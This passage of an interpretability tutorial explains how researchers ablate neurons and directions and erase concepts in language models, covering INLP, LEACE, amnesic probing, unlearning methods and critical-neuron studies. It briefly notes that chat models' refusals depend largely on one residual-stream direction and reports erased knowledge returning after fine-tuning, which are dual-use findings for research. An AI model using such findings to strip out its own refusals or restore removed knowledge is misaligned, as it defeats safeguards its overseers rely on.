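Each row of X is one stream. The layer F takes the sum of the streams, weighted by c, as input and adds its output to each stream in the proportions given by b. The matrix A mixes the streams.

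Suppose two streams each have a component of 5 along v, and a researcher ablates v in only the first. If mixing gives each stream 0.8 of its own content and 0.2 of the other's, the components become 1 and 4, so the first stream regains some of its component along v without any layer writing to it. Ablating v in both streams prevents this, because mixing two streams with no component along v cannot create one. Later layers can still write along v, as in an ordinary network.

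Peng and colleagues removed whole streams instead of directions. They set two of the four to zero at one layer and measured the change in the model's predictions as a KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical. They then restored one of the two streams and calculated

recovery = 1 − KL(one stream removed) / KL(both removed)

A high recovery means that the restored stream can largely make up for the missing one. For streams 0 and 2, restoring stream 0 recovered 80.6% and restoring stream 2 recovered 74.8%, averaged over layers. The researchers concluded that these streams are largely redundant. Recovery was less balanced for streams 1 and 3. Restoring stream 3 recovered 82.4%, but restoring stream 1 recovered only 66.6%. These two streams had similar representations, so similarity alone was not enough to tell which one the model relied on more.

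A recovery of 75% is weaker evidence of redundancy than it sounds, because KL divergence grows with the square of the disturbance when the disturbance is small. If restoring one stream halved the disturbance, the divergence would fall to a quarter, a recovery of 75%. This is only a rough guide, since removing two of four streams is not a small disturbance. Streams 2 and 3 also recovered almost equal amounts (71.5% and 72.8%), so streams 0 and 2 are not the only balanced pair.

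Setting a whole stream to zero also risks spoofing, because later layers may never have received an empty stream in training. Peng and colleagues kept the mixing weights at their values from the intact run. These weights normally depend on the streams' contents, so a network that could recompute them might compensate for a missing stream more or less than this one did. The experiment shows that one stream can partly replace another, but testing whether both hold a copy of a particular concept would require ablating that concept's direction in each stream separately and then in all of them together.

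## Removing every trace of a concept

Directional ablation sets the residual stream's component along one direction to a constant, but a model may also represent the concept along other directions. Removing a concept can mean that no linear classifier can detect it in the stream, that no classifier at all can detect it, or that it no longer affects the model's behaviour. Most erasure methods aim for the first, which is the easiest to prove.

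### Removing one probe after another

The toy nouns from earlier show why ablating a single probe's direction may not remove every trace of a concept. The probe direction, (0.89, −0.45), separated singular from plural perfectly. After ablation, the words differ only along the orthogonal direction (0.45, 0.89), with components of −0.45 for *cat*, 2.24 for *cats*, 4.02 for *dog* and 6.71 for *dogs*. A threshold at 1 still classifies three of the four words correctly.

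Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed repeating the procedure until nothing is left to find. Their method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept.
2. Project every vector onto the classifier's null space, the set of vectors for which its weights give zero. For a concept with two values, this is directional ablation of the classifier's direction.
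3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

Each round removes one dimension for a two-valued concept and up to k dimensions for a concept with k values. In the toy stream, the second round removes the only remaining dimension, so the difference between *cat* and *dog* disappears too. Ablating the mean difference would take only one round and make *cat* identical to *cats* and *dog* identical to *dogs*, but *cat* and *dog* would still differ.

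Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors, which represent words without their context. A linear classifier initially told stereotypically male words from stereotypically female ones with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) later found that a single projection along the mean difference blocked linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds did, and changed the similarities between other words less.

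### Equal averages and the smallest edit

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a constant guess achieves as low a loss as any linear classifier if and only if every class has the same average vector. The loss is the penalty that training minimises, and the result covers every convex loss, including the usual cross-entropy.

With a convex loss, the average penalty for several scores is at least as high as the penalty for their average. A linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score for the class's average vector, so replacing every example with its class average can't raise the classifier's loss. If the class averages are equal, this replacement makes all examples identical, and the classifier gives them all the same score. Its loss on the real examples therefore can't be lower than the loss of that constant guess. If the averages differ,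 a classifier can lower its cross-entropy by giving a little weight to the difference.

The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy. Suppose three singular nouns have components of −1, −1 and 2 along some direction, and three plural nouns have 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are zero, yet a threshold at zero classifies four of the six correctly. Logistic regression would not find this threshold, because giving the direction any weight raises its loss.

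Many edits make the class averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the one that moves the vectors least, measured by the mean squared distance between the original and edited vectors. It first whitens the data, which means rescaling it so that it varies equally in every direction. It then removes the directions along which the whitened data varies with the concept, and finally reverses the whitening:

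r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector, W whitens, P projects onto the directions to be removed, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. For a concept with two values, a mean difference d and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − [q·(x − μ) / q·d] d, where q = Σ⁻¹d

LEACE thus resembles a neuron with different read and write directions. It measures the concept along q, which separates the classes cleanly, and subtracts along d. Directional ablation uses d for both. For the toy nouns, q points along the probe direction, and the two edits give:

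| Word | Original | Ablating d, with its average kept | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, −1) | (3.5, 1.5) | (2, 0) |
| cats | (3, 1) | (3.5, 1.5) | (2, 0) |
| dog | (3, 3) | (2.5, 2.5) | (4, 4) |
| dogs | (5, 5) | (2.5, 2.5) | (4, 4) |

Both edits erase grammatical number completely, but ablating d moves the words by a mean squared distance of 6.5, compared with 2 for LEACE. LEACE also keeps the distance between *cat* and *dog* at 4.47, while ablating d shrinks it to 1.41 because much of the difference between the two words happens to lie along d.

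On BERT's vectors for short biographies, LEACE reduced linear classifiers to chance at predicting gender, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The guarantee that linear classifiers can do no better than chance is exact only for the data used to fit the edit. LEACE can also lengthen vectors. When Belrose and colleagues applied it at every layer of some models, the vectors in the residual stream grew until the output was unusable, so they had to blend LEACE with an ordinary projection.

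### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT relies on. They removed a property from the final layer's vectors and had BERT predict each word from what was left. In the version below, the word itself was visible in the input, so the intact model was right 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

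| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

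Probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of removal, with a rank correlation of about 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but removing phrase boundaries did no harm even though a probe finds them easily. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used them in earlier layers.

The large effects are harder to interpret. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors leaves only 30, and removing the same number at random was almost as harmful. In another control, the researchers gave the model the correct labels and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to at least 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%, evidently because INLP had removed other useful information along with the grammatical relations.

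Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. LEACE removed at most 45 directions, while their run of INLP removed up to 779.

| Word accuracy after removing | INLP | Random, as many as INLP | LEACE | Random, as many as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
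| Part of speech, fine | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal in two of the three cases, so those two results don't show that BERT uses the property. With LEACE, targeted removal always did more harm, which supports the original conclusion that BERT uses these properties, but the effects are much smaller. Removing grammatical relations causes a drop of 7 percentage points instead of 85, and removing fine-grained part of speech now has the largest effect.

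The choice of erasure method also affects which layer seems to matter most for a property. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE removed 17, so the LEACE result is more likely to reflect part of speech itself.

### What linear classifiers miss

A network can easily use some concepts that linear classifiers can't detect. Suppose plural nouns lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and singular nouns at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average to zero, so LEACE would change nothing. But two ReLU neurons with input weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have activations that sum to 2 for every plural and 0 for every singular. An MLP layer can therefore use a concept that a researcher has linearly erased from its input.

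Methods for non-linear erasure try to make the vectors statistically independent of the concept. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that non-linear classifiers could still beat chance by 8 to 14 percentage points after the best earlier methods had been applied. Their method, Obliviator, brought these classifiers close to chance by gradually reducing HSIC, a measure of dependence that is zero only when two quantities are independent. It also reduced accuracy on other tasks, though by less when the vectors came from more capable models.

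Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced this cost with an autoencoder. The encoder compresses the vector x, and the decoder must reconstruct x from the encoding and the concept label c. Training minimises

|x − dec(enc(x), c)|² + λ·HSIC(enc(x), c)

The decoder receives the label separately, so the encoding doesn't need to contain it. On BERT representations of biographies, with gender accuracy near chance, this method kept profession accuracy at about 74%. Obliviator kept it at 56%, or 61% when given the profession labels.

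Simai and colleagues prove that no classifier can read the concept if the reconstruction is perfect, the encoding is exactly independent of the concept, and the concept is independent of everything else in the vector. Training on finite data doesn't guarantee any of these conditions, so the practical evidence is that the classifiers they tried failed. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) offers another perfect eraser, but it requires knowing the distribution of the vectors, which may be hard to estimate from little data. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose, no practical method can block every non-linear classifier without destroying other information. In the worst case, a vector could hold the concept in encrypted form.

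These methods are also harder to use for studying a network, because its later layers can't use the new encoding. Decoding every input with the same label would return vectors of the original kind in which the concept no longer varies. However, when Simai and colleagues used their decoder to make Qwen2.5-7B's text less toxic, they added only the difference between two decodings to the original vector, because replacing the whole vector can let reconstruction errors build up as the model generates text. Their approach leaves in place any trace of the concept that the autoencoder missed.

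A study of a frozen model may not need complete erasure. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) points out that a frozen model can't learn to recover a concept after an intervention, whereas a newly trained probe can. Even if a new non-linear probe finds a trace of the concept, the model's existing neurons may be unable to use it. Showing that they don't requires measuring the model's behaviour.

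### Damage to related concepts

Even the smallest possible edit harms other information that is correlated with the concept. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and −1 for others, and a second encodes chest tubes in the same way. Half the patients have a tube. Of these, 80% have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of the rest. To erase the chest tube concept, LEACE sets the tube coordinate to zero and subtracts 0.6 times its old value from the lung coordinate.

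The average is now zero with or without a tube, as the linear guarantee requires. But among patients with a collapsed lung, those with a tube are at 0.4 and those without are at 1.6, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell who has a tube. The gap between the averages for the two diagnoses has also shrunk, from 2 to 1.28.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this conflict is unavoidable when a concept and a task are correlated. No edit can hide the concept from linear classifiers both overall and within each task group without also removing the linear signal for the task. In real chest X-ray data, LEACE left tube status detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their alternative equalises the averages within each diagnosis, which preserves most of the diagnostic signal but lets people guess tube status from the diagnosis.

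The same problem may explain a result from the BERT biographies. Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between how often a classifier recognised men's professions and how often it recognised women's. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the edited vectors. Gender was no longer linearly readable across the whole dataset, but the new classifier could still treat men and women in the same profession differently.

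The method used to find a direction can add to the damage. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) found in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a trained probe gives some weight to features other than the concept, even under the most favourable conditions. Projecting out the probe's direction therefore removes part of those features too.

Overlap between concepts also causes problems for methods that remove concepts from image generators. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports that erasing "horse" degraded pictures of donkeys and zebras, and that such damage grew with the strength of the erasure and the degree of overlap. Nine of ten concepts overlapped in one text encoder used by the generator SDXL, but none of five concepts overlapped measurably in an encoder used by FLUX.

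Researchers can test for this damage by checking tasks that shouldn't depend on the concept. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) did so after applying LEACE to BERT, with random erasures matched in energy as a control. Eight of 11 checks supported the claim that the effects were specific to the concept. In one of the failed checks, erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy on a reasoning task from 59% to 45.7%, but the average effect across the deeper layers was a slight improvement.

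### Concepts that return

Elazar and colleagues measured how much of an erased concept later layers restore. They removed coarse part of speech from one BERT layer and trained new probes on the layers after it. When they removed it from any of the first seven layers, the later probes were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. The later layers may have recovered the part of speech from the surrounding words, or made a surviving non-linear trace linear again.

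The word's identity probably helps the model recover its part of speech, since a model that still represents *dog* can infer that it is usually a noun. When the researchers hid the word and removed its part of speech at layer 2, probes at later layers reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, little better than the 32% from always guessing the most common label.

Belrose and colleagues dealt with this by applying LEACE at every layer, a method they call concept scrubbing. They fit an edit for the first layer, pass the edited vectors to the next layer, fit a new edit there, and repeat this for each remaining layer. Fitting all the edits on the intact model could fail, because each edit changes what later layers produce.

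Scrubbing part of speech with LEACE raised LLaMA-7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no measurable effect. A method that ignores covariance raised the error to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated the model's dependence on part of speech. LEACE may also exaggerate this dependence in other models. It raised Pythia-12B's error from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 achieved by predicting tokens from their frequencies alone, so the scrubbing seems to have disrupted more than the model's use of part of speech.

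Editing the stream also leaves a model's stored knowledge in place. Some methods instead change the weights to make a model permanently forget a subject, such as Harry Potter. Most of them edit MLP layers, but *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) argues that token embeddings hold some of this knowledge too. Its method, EMBER, breaks embeddings into features that small groups of tokens share, identifies the features related to the subject, and subtracts them from the relevant tokens' embeddings.

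Suslik and colleagues tested EMBER on 18 subjects with multiple-choice questions, for which chance is 25%. They then fine-tuned each edited model on a few paragraphs about the subject and tested it again. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 84% before editing. RMU, an existing method that scrambles the model's activations on text about the subject, cut this to 23%, but relearning brought it back to 70%. Adding EMBER limited the recovery to 47%. For CRISP, a method that suppresses sparse autoencoder features, adding EMBER lowered the score after relearning from 76% to 52%. Combining EMBER with directional ablation of the MLP weights limited recovery the most, to 35%.

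Some of the regained accuracy may come from facts in the new paragraphs, so the differences between methods are more informative than the scores. RMU's results still show that a model can answer at chance while keeping much of what it needs to answer correctly. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that even fine-tuning on unrelated data could restore erased knowledge, partly because erasure often leaves the weights close to their original values.

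EMBER's side effects were mostly limited to words closely tied to the erased subject. With Harry Potter erased, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry. With Valentine's Day erased, Llama described the scent of a rose normally but fell into a repetitive loop when asked to suggest a romantic film.

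## What happens when single neurons are removed

The effects of ablating neurons range from total collapse to nothing measurable, and neurons picked at random are usually close to the harmless end.

### Early deletion experiments

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted whole blocks of layers from trained image classifiers. In a 110-layer residual network, deleting any single block barely changed the error, except for the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. In VGG, an older design without residual connections, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance.

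The running sum explains the difference. A layer in VGG receives only the previous layer's output, so deleting a layer gives the next one an input unlike any in training. In a residual network, deleting a block removes one term from the sum. Veit and colleagues described this in terms of paths. A signal can pass through each block or skip it, so a network with 54 blocks has 2⁵⁴ paths from input to output, and deleting one block leaves half of them intact.

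Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, deleted individual units from image classifiers and measured each unit's selectivity, which is how much more it responds to one class, such as cats, than to the others. A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the network lost without it. For example, a network may recognise cats about as well after losing an easily interpreted "cat neuron".

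### A few units that a model cannot lose

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would ruin a language model. They added strong random noise to the embeddings of a 30-token passage 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed on average. They then zeroed neurons in that order, one more at each step, until the model's perplexity on the passage had risen at least tenfold.

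Removing between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to badly damage each of 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For six of them, removing three was enough. After seven were removed from Llama-3.3-70B, it answered simple questions with rows of backslashes, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose to 3.9 million, from 5.4. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama 3, so the damaged model did much worse than uniform guessing.

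After neurons were removed, three models of about 70 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks. Random guessing would score about 10% on one benchmark and 25% on another, so a score of zero means the models no longer gave answers in a usable form. The scores can't show which abilities depended on the removed neurons.

Removing random neurons did far less damage. In the same three models, perplexity rose only gradually as the researchers removed up to 1,000 of them. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing 1,000 random neurons from another part of the MLP layers raised perplexity from 18 to 113 on average. The standard deviation across 100 draws was 191, which suggests that a few draws included important neurons.

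The critical neurons were dangerous to remove only as a group. Llama-3.2-1B has four, and Qin and colleagues tested every combination:

| Neurons removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

A researcher who ablated one neuron at a time would have concluded that none of the four mattered.

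"Neuron" may also be misleading here. Most of the critical units belong to the matrix that produces an MLP layer's output, so each one seems to be a single entry of the layer's output vector. Thousands of neurons, each with its own read and write vectors, contribute to every such entry. Removing three of these units may therefore remove much more than three neurons in the usual sense.

Qin and colleagues also multiplied the seven critical outputs in Llama-3.3-70B by different factors. Halving them raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, but reducing them to 30% of their original size raised it to 2,194. Reversing their sign gave a perplexity of 26, compared with 3.9 million for setting them to zero. Reversal changes an output by twice as much as zeroing does, so if these outputs carried detailed information about the text, reversing them should have done at least as much harm. The model's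 performance seems to depend much more on the size of these outputs than on their sign.

This pattern fits the massive activations that early MLP layers write at the first token, which support attention sinks and hold almost no information about the text. Qin and colleagues suggest a link with attention sinks but did not test it. Removing up to 1,000 neurons in order of activation size did only moderate damage, which fits less well. They argue that the critical neurons are not merely outliers in scale, since the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. That test rules out rounding errors but not abnormally large outputs, which can occur at any precision. If the link with massive activations is right, these experiments show that language models depend on an internal mechanism, but give little evidence about where the models store their knowledge of language.

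### Neurons whose negative inputs serve grammar

In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) made a smaller change that had a more specific effect. They studied Wasserstein neurons, which give very different responses to similar inputs. Over ordinary text, the dot products of most neurons' inputs with their read vectors roughly follow a bell curve, but those of Wasserstein neurons do not. They are named after the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Earlier work had found that removing these neurons altogether severely damages a model.

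In models with smooth activation functions, much of the unusual structure lies among the negative dot products. One Wasserstein neuron in Pythia-1.4B, for example, separates *for* from *the* by giving them negative values of different sizes. ReLU would turn both values into zero, but GELU preserves some of the difference because it turns −0.5 into about −0.15 and −3 into almost zero.

Kong and colleagues set negative gate values to zero in the 1% of neurons per layer with the most unusual distributions in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, which have gated neurons. Each of these neurons then writes nothing on tokens where its gate product is negative, so it is ablated on those tokens and left intact on the rest.

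The grammar test used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as the form of a verb, and measured how often the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Accuracy fell substantially in all three models, though less in Qwen. Making the same change to an equal number of random neurons had little effect.

A second control applied the change to the neurons with the least unusual distributions, adding more of them until perplexity rose as much as it had with the Wasserstein neurons. This took 20% of the neurons in each layer of Qwen, 40% in Llama and 50% in Mistral, yet grammatical accuracy hardly changed. The grammatical errors caused by changing the Wasserstein neurons therefore can't be just the result of a generally worse model. Llama was worse at predicting articles, auxiliary verbs, particles and punctuation under the Wasserstein intervention than under the matched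 control, but not at predicting nouns, verbs or adjectives.

When Kong and colleagues made the change only in the first four of Llama's 32 layers, errors on words such as *any*, which usually need a negative earlier in the sentence, rose by 20%. The same change in later layers had much weaker effects.

There is good evidence that these neurons play a role in grammar, but the researchers directly tested no other ability. The neurons might also matter for arithmetic or for understanding people's motives, in which case "syntax neurons" would be too narrow a name.

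### Losses confined to one ability

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested models on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers. For instance, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is".

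They scored every MLP neuron by

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient estimates how much a small rise in the activation favours the original answer. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 after "keys" and 1 after "key", and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the logit of "are" relative to "is". Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron that detects the plural without affecting the choice of verb scores zero.

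For each task, Han and colleagues selected the 0.1% of positive-scoring neurons with the highest scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then applied counterfactual ablation while the model worked on a different task, replacing each selected neuron's activation with the one it would have had on the other prompt in the pair. Averaged over six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

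| Source of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference was statistically significant for every domain except social reasoning.

If the researchers had ablated only the language neurons, the result would have been much weaker evidence of specialisation, because any damage of that size might impair grammar tasks first. Neuropsychologists face the same problem when a brain injury impairs one ability and spares another. They look for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs ability A but spares B, and a different injury does the reverse. If A were just more fragile, an injury bad enough to impair B should have impaired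 A as well.

Han and colleagues found that ablating language neurons hardly affected reasoning, and that ablating neurons from the three reasoning domains lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points on average. No single ranking of the tasks from fragile to robust can explain both results.

In a free-text example, the researchers also asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. The model reached the right conclusions in faulty grammar when its language neurons were set to zero, and wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions when its physical-reasoning neurons were set to zero. This is one question to one model, and the researchers had to remove the top 5% of neurons to make the effects visible. The neurons are less specialised at that threshold. Ablating 5% lowered the same model's task scores by 43 points within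 a domain and 17 points across domains.

The losses are large partly because counterfactual ablation inserts evidence for the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, it lowered accuracy on physical reasoning by 14.9 points, while replacing the same neurons' activations with their averages lowered it by only 1.8 points. Using averages lowered accuracy in other domains by 0.6 points, so these neurons still affect physical reasoning more than other domains, but the model can do most of its physical reasoning without them.

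A double dissociation doesn't show what the neurons compute. Han and colleagues scored neurons at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, and most of the arithmetic tasks end in a number, so neurons that only help to write numbers would look like arithmetic neurons. They showed that similarity between the prompts doesn't fully explain the result, but did not run the same check on the answers. However, GPT-2, which fails nearly all of the reasoning tasks, showed no clear separation between the three kinds of reasoning, so the pattern does seem to depend on being able to solve the problems.

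A loss can also look selective because the researchers ran too few tests. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, found neurons in the small model Qwen3.5-2B that affect how it responds to false statements. In one test, the user objected to the model's correct answer to a factual question and proposed a wrong one. The intact model gave in on 11 of 30 questions, but with 20 neurons ablated it never did. However, when the user's first message contained a common misconception, the intact model corrected it on 51.5% of prompts, while the model with 10 neurons ablated never did. Liu and colleagues concluded that the neurons make the model question whatever someone has just asserted, which helps it correct false statements but also leads it to doubt its own correct answers.

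The model seemed to retain its knowledge after ablation. When the researchers suggested that London was the capital of France, the ablated model first agreed, then named Paris as the capital.

### Removal without effect

Ablating carefully chosen neurons often changes nothing. Liu and colleagues applied their method to eight behaviours of Qwen3-4B. For six of them, including factual recall, arithmetic and the choice between English and Chinese, ablating the 50 highest-ranked neurons had no measurable effect.

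Their method scores a neuron as

score = (d·w) × Δa

where w is the neuron's write vector and Δa is the change in its activation between two versions of a prompt. For the choice of language, d is the difference between the average unembedding vectors of some common English words and some common Chinese characters. Ablating up to 200 of the top-ranked neurons never made the model answer an English prompt in Chinese.

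The score helps explain the failure. According to Liu and colleagues, these neurons ranked highly because their activations changed a lot between languages, although their write vectors hardly pointed along d. Any ranking produces a top 50, even if no neuron on the list has much influence. The score also counts only a neuron's direct effect, so an early neuron that influences the language through later layers can rank low. All 50 neurons were in the last four of the model's 36 layers.

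Adding the direction d to the stream at layer 20 of Qwen3-4B made the model answer in Chinese on 99.1% of 580 English prompts. The addition had no effect from layer 24 onwards, which suggests that the output language was already set before the signal reached the ablated neurons. But the measured differences between activations in this model grew several hundredfold from the first layer to the last, so an addition of fixed size may have been too small to matter in the late layers.

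The success of adding the direction was also limited to 3 of 19 models, all from the Qwen family. In the others, including every Llama and Gemma model, adding it either did nothing or produced degenerate text. The contrast between a failed ablation and a successful addition therefore holds for only a few models. The two interventions also test different things. Adding d shows that a strong push towards Chinese is enough to change the language, while ablation tests whether particular neurons are necessary for English, and the model may have many others that favour English.

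Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, combined removal with addition. They selected neurons that are active mostly for one or two of 21 languages, then asked Llama-3.1-8B simple questions in one language and tried to make it answer in another. Raising the activations of the target language's neurons worked in 43.3% of cases. This rose to 55.4% when they also set the source language's neurons to zero or a slightly negative value. Removing one language's neurons doesn't by itself specify which other language the model should use.

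In another test, Gurgurov and colleagues deactivated the neurons of widely used languages, one language after another, while asking the model 70 English questions. The model switched to the next most probable language. This ablation was very different from the one that produced the null result in Qwen, so the two results may not conflict. Gurgurov and colleagues chose neurons by which language activates them, found hundreds for some languages, and located most of them in layers 17 to 28 of a 32-layer model. Liu and colleagues removed at most 200, chosen by their direct effect on the output. A failed ablation is therefore evidence about the selected neurons, but much weaker evidence that no group of neurons controls the behaviour.

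### Removing erasure neurons

None of these experiments selected neurons by comparing their read and write vectors, so they don't show how a model behaves without its erasure neurons. Kearney, and Gerstner and Schütze, did compare those vectors but didn't test this either.

In the closest result, Liu and colleagues ablated neurons linked to writing code in SmolLM3-3B, another small language model, and the model became more inclined to produce code. They interpret these neurons as suppressors that training on human feedback added to hold back a habit from earlier training. But they found the neurons through their effect on the output, and did not test whether the neurons respond to the signal they oppose. The neurons could suppress code in response to something else in the prompt, such as a request for an explanation in words.

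Some of the critical units that Qin and colleagues found are in the last layers, where Llama models normally cancel their massive activations. Removing such a unit might prevent the cancellation, but the researchers did not examine this.

Removing an erasure neuron should leave the signal it erases stronger than usual, so any behaviour that signal promotes could become more frequent. Many ablation studies measure only declines in performance, and would count this change as one if the stronger signal made predictions worse. Perplexity rises both when a model lacks information it needs and when it keeps too much of a signal it should have discarded.

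A researcher could separate these explanations by removing r, the direction the neuron reads, from the stream just before the neuron's layer, and then ablating the neuron. Ablating it should change nothing if the neuron affects behaviour only by erasing r. If the model's answers still change, the neuron must also do something else, such as adding a constant vector or writing along a second direction.

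## What happens when a single direction is removed

Ablating one direction removes a single number per token from a residual stream that holds thousands. This nearly abolishes some behaviours and has no measurable effect on others. In the best-known case, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that chat models' refusals depend largely on one direction, though later work suggests that several contribute.

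### The link between successive answers

Armstrong came closest to removing a behaviour completely, in experiments on how a model's answer to one yes/no question shifts its answer to the next. Armstrong measured this shift in the log-odds of "Yes" on the second question, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to the probability of "No". If the log-odds are 3 after an earlier "Yes" and 1 after an earlier "No", the coupling between the questions is the difference, 2.

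To find the direction, Armstrong subtracted the stream at the token "No" from the stream at the token "Yes" and averaged the difference over many questions. Armstrong then removed this direction at every token, but only in the layers where later tokens pick up the earlier answer. In 19 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters, this left between −0.03 and 0.15 of the coupling, where 1 means no change and a negative value means a slight reversal. Removing a random direction in the same layers left 0.75 in the smallest model and between 0.87 and 1.06 in the other 18.

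The random directions were a weak control. In Gemma-2-27B, the variance of ordinary text along Armstrong's direction was 63 times the average for a direction. However, the ablation also worked in the model with the lowest ratio, 1.8, so the amount it removes can't fully explain the result.

Armstrong also tested whether the rest of the difference between "Yes" and "No" matters. At one layer, Armstrong added this difference to the "No" conversation in two parts. The part outside the shared direction, and so specific to the question, reproduced at most 0.16 of the coupling.

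This direction seems to record which answer the model gave, but the effect of that record on later answers depends on the model and the prompt, so it would be a mistake to call it a consistency direction. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, only 12% of question pairs had a positive coupling, so an earlier "Yes" usually made a later "Yes" less likely. When the system prompt described the model as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, 81% of pairs had a positive coupling.

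In some models, removing the direction also changes answers to questions asked with no earlier answer before them. Even when the ablation skipped the first token, Qwen3-1.7B kept its original answer to only 60% of these questions and Qwen3-4B to 66%, while 16 of the 19 models kept theirs to at least 90%. Armstrong concluded that the direction carries part of a general tendency to answer yes or no, so in a few models the ablation removed more than the influence of the earlier answer.

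### Asking a question instead of answering

Jalal-Kamali's ablation of a direction for clarifying questions had a large but incomplete effect. Llama 3.3 70B received 100 requests that conflict mildly with common values, such as one for a message with an unkind premise, and asked for clarification on 42 of them. Jalal-Kamali used half the requests to find the direction, taking the mean difference at the last prompt token between requests that led to a clarifying question and those that did not. The other half served as the test set, and the two halves then swapped roles.

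| Requests tested | Clarifying questions, no ablation | Fitted direction ablated | Random direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Second half | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

In the first test, the model stopped asking on 14 requests and started asking on two others. In the second, it stopped on 18 and started on none.

An imprecise estimate of the direction may explain some of the surviving questions. The directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.82. If both are independent, equally noisy estimates of the same underlying direction, each has a cosine of about 0.91 with it, since 0.91 squared is roughly 0.82. Ablating either one would then leave 18% of the signal along the underlying direction.

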